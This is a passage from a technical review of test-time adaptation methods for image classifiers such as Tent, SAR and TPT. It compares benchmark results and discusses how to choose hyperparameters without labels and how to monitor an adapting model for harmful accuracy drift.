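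- One has the features (0.5, 1). The product is 0.5 · 2 = 1, so the step increases the separation between the species, although the label is wrong. The animal has unusually clear stripes, and the step makes the model rely more on stripes.
- The other has the features (−0.5, 2). The product is −1, so the step reduces the separation. Here the green background outweighed the stripes.

Correct predictions on other images can also limit the damage. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) ran Tent for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10-C. For most wrongly classified images, the model became less confident in the label it had originally predicted, even though the entropy loss pushes that confidence up. Correctly classified images with the same predicted label probably outweighed the wrongly classified ones. This protection might be weaker for similar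 species, because correctly classified images of species A would also pull predictions for similar images of species B toward A.

The benefit does not last indefinitely. Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 steps and found that the features of test images formed tighter clusters throughout. Accuracy rose while these clusters stayed near the training images of the corresponding classes, and fell once they drifted away. *COME* (2024) reports a similar reversal under Tent, with the false positive rate falling briefly and then rising quickly.

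Press and colleagues used only 16 broad categories in their cluster analysis because many ImageNet classes are very similar. Their results therefore don't show whether two similar species would form separate clusters or merge into one.

*Beyond Entropy* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025), which introduced ReCAP, studied images with similar features but different predictions. Suppose the example above includes a second picture with nearly the same features but probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The two steps together raise the logits of A and B by 0.076 each and lower that of C by 0.153, which makes C less likely for both pictures but does not separate A from B.

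Hu and colleagues compared each image with 256 neighboring points in feature space, using ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. Tent-style adaptation collapsed when it used confident images whose neighbors received different predictions. Adapting on only the images with consistent neighbors worked about as well as adapting on both groups. This supports the idea that adaptation is risky near the boundary between similar classes. However, the researchers varied the order and frequency of the labels, not the similarity of the classes.

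### Many classes in a small batch

If all classes were equally common, a batch of 64 pictures would contain on average about 54 of iWildCam's 182 classes or 41 of Office-Home's 65, and nearly always all seven in PACS. Real batches from iWildCam contain fewer classes because a few species account for most of the pictures.

Missing classes affect the normalization statistics only if they differ from the classes present. RxRx1 has 1,139 classes, but they look similar, which may be why ARM-BN still gained on it. Similarity between classes therefore makes the statistics safer but the entropy step riskier. ARM-BN does not minimize entropy, so its gain does not show whether Tent would work with that many classes.

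The entropy step can also lower the logits of classes missing from the batch, but mostly those that resemble a class in it. For a prediction with an entropy of 1.08, a step of size 1 lowers the logit of a class with probability 0.25 by 0.076, and that of a class with probability 0.001 by only 0.006. Adding many unrelated animal classes to the label set would therefore have little effect on the update.

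The number of classes may matter indirectly, through the filters that remove uncertain images. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced EATA, found that some high-entropy images give unreliable gradients and can reduce accuracy. SAR sets its cutoff at 0.4 times the maximum entropy, which grows with the number of classes. For PACS, the cutoff would be 0.78, so the filter would reject the three-way guess above. For iWildCam, it would be 2.08, so the filter would accept a prediction spread evenly over eight species. A cutoff suited to broad classes may therefore admit the ambiguous images that the hypothesis concerns.

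### Comparisons with different numbers of classes

The simple methods gain more on PACS, which has seven classes, than on Office-Home, which has 65. But the two datasets also differ in their drawings and in the number of images per class, and in most studies the source model's accuracy before adaptation differs too. That initial accuracy matters even when the classes stay the same. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), which uses only the ten classes of CIFAR-10-C, Tent's advantage was greatest on the most severely corrupted images.

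Other pairs of datasets do not follow the expected order. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, Tent gained twice as much on DomainNet126 as on Office-Home, although DomainNet126 has nearly twice as many classes. With CLIP as the source model, the advantage of PACS over Office-Home is also inconsistent. Tent gained 0.9 points on PACS and 0.6 on Office-Home in *BATCLIP*, but 0.5 on PACS and 0.9 on Office-Home in *CLIPTTA*.

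Both papers also tested the same CLIP vision transformer on image datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, using the same 15 types of corruption. The table gives the changes from unadapted CLIP in percentage points.

| Method and study | CIFAR-10-C, 10 classes | CIFAR-100-C, 100 classes | ImageNet-C, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, *BATCLIP* | +0.9 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| SAR, *BATCLIP* | +6.2 | +5.4 | +5.2 |
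| Tent, *CLIPTTA* | −3.8 | −3.8 | −7.9 |
| SAR, *CLIPTTA* | +7.6 | +8.0 | +8.1 |

SAR's gains hardly change between 10 and 1,000 classes. Tent does worst with 1,000 classes in both studies, but it is not consistently worse with 100 than with 10. The type of corruption has a much larger effect than the number of classes. In *BATCLIP*, Tent's results on the ten-class images range from a loss of 23 points with shot noise to a gain of 18 points with altered contrast.

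The comparison changes the photographs as well as the number of classes, and unadapted accuracy falls from about 60% to 25%. *CLIPTTA* reports results on two sets of uncorrupted images where CLIP's unadapted accuracy is similar, at 68.1% on CIFAR-100 and 66.7% on ImageNet. Tent gained 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.2 on ImageNet, as the hypothesis predicts. But the ImageNet test set is five times as large, so Tent also made five times as many updates, which gives errors more time to accumulate.

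The choice of loss can matter more than the number of classes. *CLIPTTA* replaces Tent's loss with one that lets the predictions for other images in the batch shift an image away from its predicted class. On ImageNet-C, this loss alone raised accuracy from 25.5% to 40.3%, while Tent lowered it to 17.6%.

With a conventional network, the entropy step has helped more when there were more classes. Wang and colleagues found that Tent reduced the error by 3.0 points more than BN adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, and by 5.3 points more on CIFAR-100-C.

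One result does support the concern about false confidence. *MIRA* (2026) ran Tent on CLIP with ten times the usual learning rate. The adapted model's average confidence was 94% on CIFAR-10-C, where its accuracy was 53%, and 84% on CIFAR-100-C, where its accuracy was 28%. The gap was larger with 100 classes, but it was already severe with ten, and these are single runs at an extreme setting.

### A benchmark of vision-language models

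*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods for vision-language models. It used the same text template, image alterations and order of test images for every method, along with each method's recommended settings. Sheng and Liang also helped develop R-TPT, one of the methods tested.

The benchmark covers ten datasets labelled fine-grained, along with ImageNet and four ImageNet variants. Only five of the ten consist mainly of similar classes within one category: 37 cat and dog breeds, 196 car models, 102 types of flower, 101 types of food and 100 types of aircraft. The other five cover general objects, scenes, textures, land use and human actions. The four ImageNet variants contain, respectively, newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs that standard models misclassify.

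The table divides the datasets accordingly and gives the average change in accuracy from unadapted CLIP, in percentage points, for a vision transformer. The first three methods lower entropy on altered copies of a single image. TPT adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction over the copies more confident, R-TPT adjusts it to make the prediction for each copy more confident, and TTL trains small additional layers in the image encoder. TDA and ECALP use no gradients. TDA stores features from earlier test images, and ECALP spreads labels between similar images.

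| Method | Five datasets of similar classes | Five other datasets | Four ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | +0.3 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| R-TPT | +0.4 | −0.1 | +4.4 |
| TTL | 0.0 | +0.5 | +5.3 |
| TDA | +1.0 | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| ECALP | +2.6 | +5.8 | +1.7 |

The entropy methods gain almost nothing on classes that are similar to each other, but they gain 4 to 5 points on the ImageNet variants, which have 200 or 1,000 classes. A large number of classes therefore does not prevent gains by itself. TPT gained 2.9 points on the 397 scene classes but lost 1.0 on the 37 pet breeds.

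The evidence about similarity is less clear, because R-TPT and TTL gained little on the five other datasets too. Their small gains there are partly due to a dataset of satellite images with only ten types of land use, on which R-TPT lost 7.3 points while ECALP gained 13.5. ECALP also gained 5.3 points on flowers, so unlabeled images of similar classes can contain useful information that methods working on one image at a time miss.

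With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, six of the seven methods tested lowered average accuracy on the ten datasets, but six of the seven raised it on the ImageNet variants.

Adaptation also made the predictions overconfident, and not only on fine distinctions. Using a convolutional version of CLIP, Sheng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. TPT raised it from 5.7% to 11.3% on the ten datasets and from 6.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet and its variants. The rise was larger on ImageNet and its variants, where TPT also improved accuracy more.

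Vempati, Kadava and Mopuri report a similar pattern in *IMA & TMA* for a newer entropy method, which learns a separate matrix for each test image to transform CLIP's text features. One version left average accuracy on the same ten datasets at 63.7% and raised it on the ImageNet variants from 57.2% to 60.8%. R-TPT scored 61.2% on the ten datasets in their comparison and 63.9% in the benchmark, although unadapted CLIP scored 63.7% in both. Differences in setup can therefore change accuracy by more than most of the gains discussed here.

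These ten datasets test fine distinctions between classes, but not the domain changes in WILDS. The pet and car photographs do not come from a new camera site, and the satellite images do not test a change of year or region. Entropy methods may gain little on these datasets because there is little shift to correct, regardless of how similar the classes look. The benchmark also runs these methods episodically, so errors can't accumulate.

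### Similar species on iWildCam

Entropy minimization can work on iWildCam with all 182 classes. After MABN had adapted the network to each camera, applying Tent to the affine parameters slightly raised both accuracy and macro F1. Similar species may still limit the gain.

Grouping similar species would separate the effect of their similarity from that of the cameras. Researchers could run Tent twice on the same pictures and network, once with the entropy over all species and once with the entropy over groups of similar species. In the second run, they would first add up the probabilities within each group. If A, B and C belonged to one group, the example picture would have a group probability of 1 and an entropy of zero, so Tent would not push the network towards any one of them. If this version performed better on the original species labels, guesses between similar species would be a likely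 cause of the harm. If both versions failed equally, the more likely causes would be the cameras, the batch statistics or the class frequencies.

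## Choosing settings and detecting harm without labels

A user who deploys an adapting model has no test labels for choosing its settings or detecting when it gets worse. On these datasets, the settings can matter more than the decision to adapt. Online Tent gains less than 2 points on Office-Home in both independent benchmarks, while changing its optimizer from SGD to Adam lowers macro F1 on iWildCam by 11.6 points.

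### Learning rate and number of steps

Zhao and colleagues tested how sensitive Tent is to the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch, using CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
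| 0.005 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 33.7 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 19.4 |

The worst setting reaches 14.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. SHOT ranged from 74.1% to 9.7% in the same test.

Accuracy depends mostly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which roughly measures how far Tent moves the parameters on each batch. Accuracy is 73.3% or 73.7% when this product is 0.005, 63.5% or 62.3% when it is 0.02, and 26.7% or 30.5% when it is 0.05. A learning rate that works well with one step can therefore fail with five.

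Even choosing settings with test labels doesn't fully solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues ran SHOT with their oracle selection on the same noisy photographs, accuracy rose over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. Tent and NOTE had the same problem. If 30 steps get one more image right than three steps do, oracle selection keeps the result of all 30, even if the extra steps make the model worse on later images.

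Penalizing weights for moving away from their original values, or randomly resetting some of them, reduced the damage. But both methods add settings of their own, and the results still varied widely with the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Selection rules behind the published results

Published scores come from settings chosen by several different rules, some of which a deployed system could not use. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, point out that most papers list their final settings without explaining how they chose them. They know of only two earlier papers that chose settings without target labels. In one of these, Rusak and colleagues tuned the settings on ImageNet-C and reused them on other datasets. The count leaves out Iwasawa and Matsuo, who chose settings using held-out images from the training domains.

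| Selection rule | Example | Could a deployed system use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the test images | Zhao and colleagues | No |
| One labeled validation task per dataset | Yu and colleagues | Yes, if a similar labeled task exists |
| Held-out images from the training domains | Iwasawa and Matsuo | Yes, before the training data become unavailable |
| Settings carried over from corrupted photographs | Rusak and colleagues | Yes |
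| Fixed defaults | Zhang and colleagues, for Tent | Yes |

A labeled validation task is realistic for an organization that has already labeled data from several sites. On iWildCam, for example, a researcher could tune on the 32 cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. Fixed defaults require no data but can be harmful, as Tent's results with Adam show. Corrupted photographs are easy to produce, but the best settings for noise and blur may not suit drawings or a new camera.

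### Tests of selection without target labels

Cygert and colleagues compared these options for seven methods on five datasets, including DomainNet126. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for each method, and eight more for SAR and EATA, which have additional settings. Five of their selection rules use no labels from the target data:

- Source accuracy favors settings that leave the adapted model accurate on labeled images from the training domain.
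- Transfer uses the settings that worked best on ImageNet-C, or on CIFAR-100-C when ImageNet-C is the target.
- Entropy favors the most confident predictions.
- Consistency favors models that give similar predictions for altered copies of an image.
- Neighborhood density favors models whose features form dense groups with the same predicted label.

For comparison, they also chose settings using either the labels of 100 random test images or all the test labels. On DomainNet126, the source model was trained on photographs and then adapted to the other three styles one after another, in batches of ten images. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 54.7%. The table gives the accuracy after adaptation, in percent.

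| Method | Source accuracy | Transfer | Consistency | 100 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 49.9 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| EATA | 50.2 | 53.4 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| SAR | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| MEMO | 54.0 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 54.0 |
| AdaContrast | 56.5 | 55.7 | 19.6 | 54.3 | 56.5 |

Only AdaContrast improves on the source model. Tent loses 2.5 points even with the best settings, although it gained 3.8 in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. The small batches probably explain much of the difference, since Yu and colleagues used batches of 64 images and adapted to one domain at a time. The rules choose only among adapted models, so none could select the unadapted source model, which would have been the best choice for four of these five methods.

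Choosing settings by entropy gave Tent an accuracy of only 8.2%. Tent already minimizes entropy, so this rule favors the runs that have reduced it most, including runs that have collapsed. Cygert and colleagues recommend a measure that the method does not itself optimize, such as consistency for Tent or neighborhood density for AdaContrast. Settings chosen this way usually scored within a few points of the best ones. A measure that merely resembles the training objective can also fail, as it did for AdaContrast (19.6%).

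Settings chosen on ImageNet-C transferred well to ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, where Tent reached 38.9%, the same as with settings chosen using test labels. But when the researchers repeated the test stream ten times, the transferred settings gave only 20.2%, while the best settings still gave 38.9%. Settings that are safe on one stream can therefore be harmful on a longer one, just as a safe learning rate can become harmful with more steps per batch.

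The selection rule also changes which method looks best. Averaged over the five datasets, EATA ranks second and Tent sixth when the researchers choose settings using all the test labels (oracle selection), but Tent does better than EATA under four of the five label-free rules. Oracle selection favors methods with more settings, because a larger search has more chances to find a good combination. This is a reason for caution about rankings based on it, including those of Zhao and colleagues.

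All of these rules compare complete runs, so a user must run every candidate over the stream before choosing. Deciding after a short trial is risky. In one test of SAR on ImageNet-R, the settings that ranked highest on consistency worked best at first, but their accuracy then fell steadily. Better settings overtook them in the consistency ranking only around the 1,100th batch.

Settings chosen with 100 labels were usually within a point of the best. A sample this small can easily reveal a collapse, but it can't reliably detect a gain of 2 points. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the images, the estimated difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √0.10/√100, or 3.2 points. Reducing this to 1 point would take labeling about 1,000 randomly chosen images.

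### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Another approach estimates the accuracy on the new images without any of their labels. It relies on a pattern that researchers have found across many networks and datasets. If one plots each network's accuracy on new images against its accuracy on images like the training data, the points often lie close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

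where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Finding a and b this way requires labels from both domains. However, the share of images on which two networks give the same prediction often follows the same line, and measuring this agreement requires no labels. A user can estimate a and b from agreement and then convert a known source accuracy into an estimate for the new domain. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, for example, a source accuracy of 90% becomes about 80%.

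For some shifts, the points are too scattered for this to work. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that adaptation often restores the pattern. Their explanation starts from two classes with normally distributed features, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has the accuracy

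Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)).

If the shift only multiplies the means by α and the spread by γ, the expression inside Φ changes by the factor α/γ for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ. A shift that changes the direction of the means affects each classifier differently, so they no longer lie on one line.

On CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the class means of clean and noisy images rose from 0.69 before adaptation to 0.99 after Tent. A similarity of 1 indicates the same direction, so Tent had removed most of the change in direction and left mainly a change in scale. The predicted slope of 0.75 was close to the measured 0.78. The change in scale can still be large, so a reliable estimate does not imply high accuracy.

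The next table shows results on two WILDS datasets, in percentage points. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps weights near their original values. The last column is the average difference between estimated and actual accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Classification error | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, no adaptation | 34.1 | 13.5 |
| Camelyon17, Tent | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Camelyon17, ETA | 16.4 | 1.4 |
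| iWildCam, no adaptation | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| iWildCam, Tent | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| iWildCam, ETA | 46.5 | 2.8 |

On Camelyon17, R² for accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.97 with Tent, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. The estimates became precise enough to easily detect Tent's gain of almost 20 points.

Kim and colleagues report that the relationship strengthened on iWildCam too, but the estimates barely improved. The estimates are typically off by as much as Tent's 2.9-point gain, so they would be a poor basis for deciding whether to adapt. Zhang and colleagues instead found a small loss with Tent. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of many networks they had trained themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the macro F1 of three published ones. Tent may have improved recognition of common animals without helping with rare ones.

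On FMoW, the points were close to a line before and after adaptation with SHOT, Tent or ETA, although none of these methods improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that the line can help predict whether adaptation will succeed. But they give no estimation errors for FMoW, and an estimate of average accuracy would not show accuracy in the weakest region.

They also used the relationship to choose Tent's settings, by taking the model with the highest source accuracy. On Camelyon17, the chosen model was 1.1 points below the best when they varied the learning rate and 1.4 points below when they varied the batch size. When they chose the learning rate by entropy instead, the model was 48.4 points below the best. They did not run this test on iWildCam or FMoW. In the study by Cygert and colleagues, choosing by source accuracy left Tent 2.3 points below its best result on DomainNet126, possibly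 because this rule also favors models that have hardly adapted.

The relationship failed in some cases outside WILDS. On ImageNet-C, models with very small learning rates did not lie on the line, and the chosen learning rate was 9.7 points worse than the best. For T3A on noisy CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.80 for accuracy but only 0.46 for agreement, probably because T3A leaves the features misaligned. Agreement is therefore a doubtful guide for T3A. The relationship was also less consistent for networks with layer normalization.

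### Monitoring a model in use

Good initial settings don't guarantee that a model stays accurate. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer and colleagues propose an alarm for a model that changes during use. It tracks the average error since deployment,

R̄_t = (1/t) · Σ R_k(p_k),

where R_k(p_k) is the error rate of the model p_k on the images arriving at step k. The alarm sounds when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error in the training domain, plus a tolerance of 5 points. In the experiments, the guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 20%, however long the stream runs.

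Since the true errors are unknown, the method counts uncertain predictions. For classification error, and leaving aside the margins for sampling error, the lower bound is

share of uncertain predictions in the stream − share of uncertain but correct predictions on source images.

If 30% of predictions in the stream are uncertain, and 8% of predictions on source images are uncertain but correct, the estimated error is at least 22%. Tent makes all predictions more confident, so the method uses 1,000 labeled source images to adjust the threshold for "uncertain" after each update. A user without source data can't do this.

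The guarantee assumes that the share of correct but uncertain predictions on new images does not exceed the share on source images by more than the share of confident mistakes. Checking this requires test labels. Schirmer and colleagues checked it and found that it held almost throughout for adapted models, with slight violations early in some streams, including FMoW-Time. The guarantee also assumes that images are independent, and a burst of pictures of one animal would violate that.

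The alarm went off for Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on the Yearbook portraits, where the error had exceeded the limit. There was no false alarm on FMoW-Time, where the error stayed within the limit. The alarm also detected a collapse that the researchers deliberately caused by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1 on mildly noisy ImageNet photographs. For T3A, uncertainty gave too weak a bound under severe noise, and distance to the nearest class prototype worked better.

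However, the alarm does not show whether adaptation is helping, because it compares the adapted model with the source model's performance in the training domain, not on the same new images. Judging by the earlier results for BN adaptation, the alarm sounds on Yearbook, where adaptation probably helps, but not on FMoW-Time, where it probably does slight harm. The alarm's comparison suits its purpose of showing when a model needs retraining, but a user deciding whether to switch off adaptation needs to compare the two models on the new images.

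*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes resetting a model only when its predictions concentrate on a few classes. A full reset at fixed intervals discards useful changes along with harmful ones, and accuracy then takes time to recover. The paper checks this concentration, as a warning sign, against accuracy on CCC-Hard, a stream of changing image corruptions. The sign might be misleading at a single wildlife camera, where predictions can concentrate on deer because most of the animals are deer.

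*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines time-series forecasting systems that use the same stream of scores to adapt and to raise alarms. Consecutive 96-step labels share 95 values. This overlap can invalidate the guarantee against false alarms, which holds only if the order of the scores carries no information. Alarms also occurred with models that were not adapting. Neighboring pictures from one camera can be similarly dependent, although image labels do not overlap.

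A few true labels would make monitoring easier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with synthetic labels for the unlabeled data and reports more accurate and timely monitoring than existing methods.

A user could find out whether adaptation helps by running the source model alongside the adapted one and labeling only images on which they disagree. When the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those images don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of the images, labeling 100 randomly chosen disagreements estimates this difference with a standard error of at most 1 point, compared with up to 3.2 points for 100 random images from the whole stream. Macro F1 would require more labels, since a random sample of disagreements may contain few rare animals.
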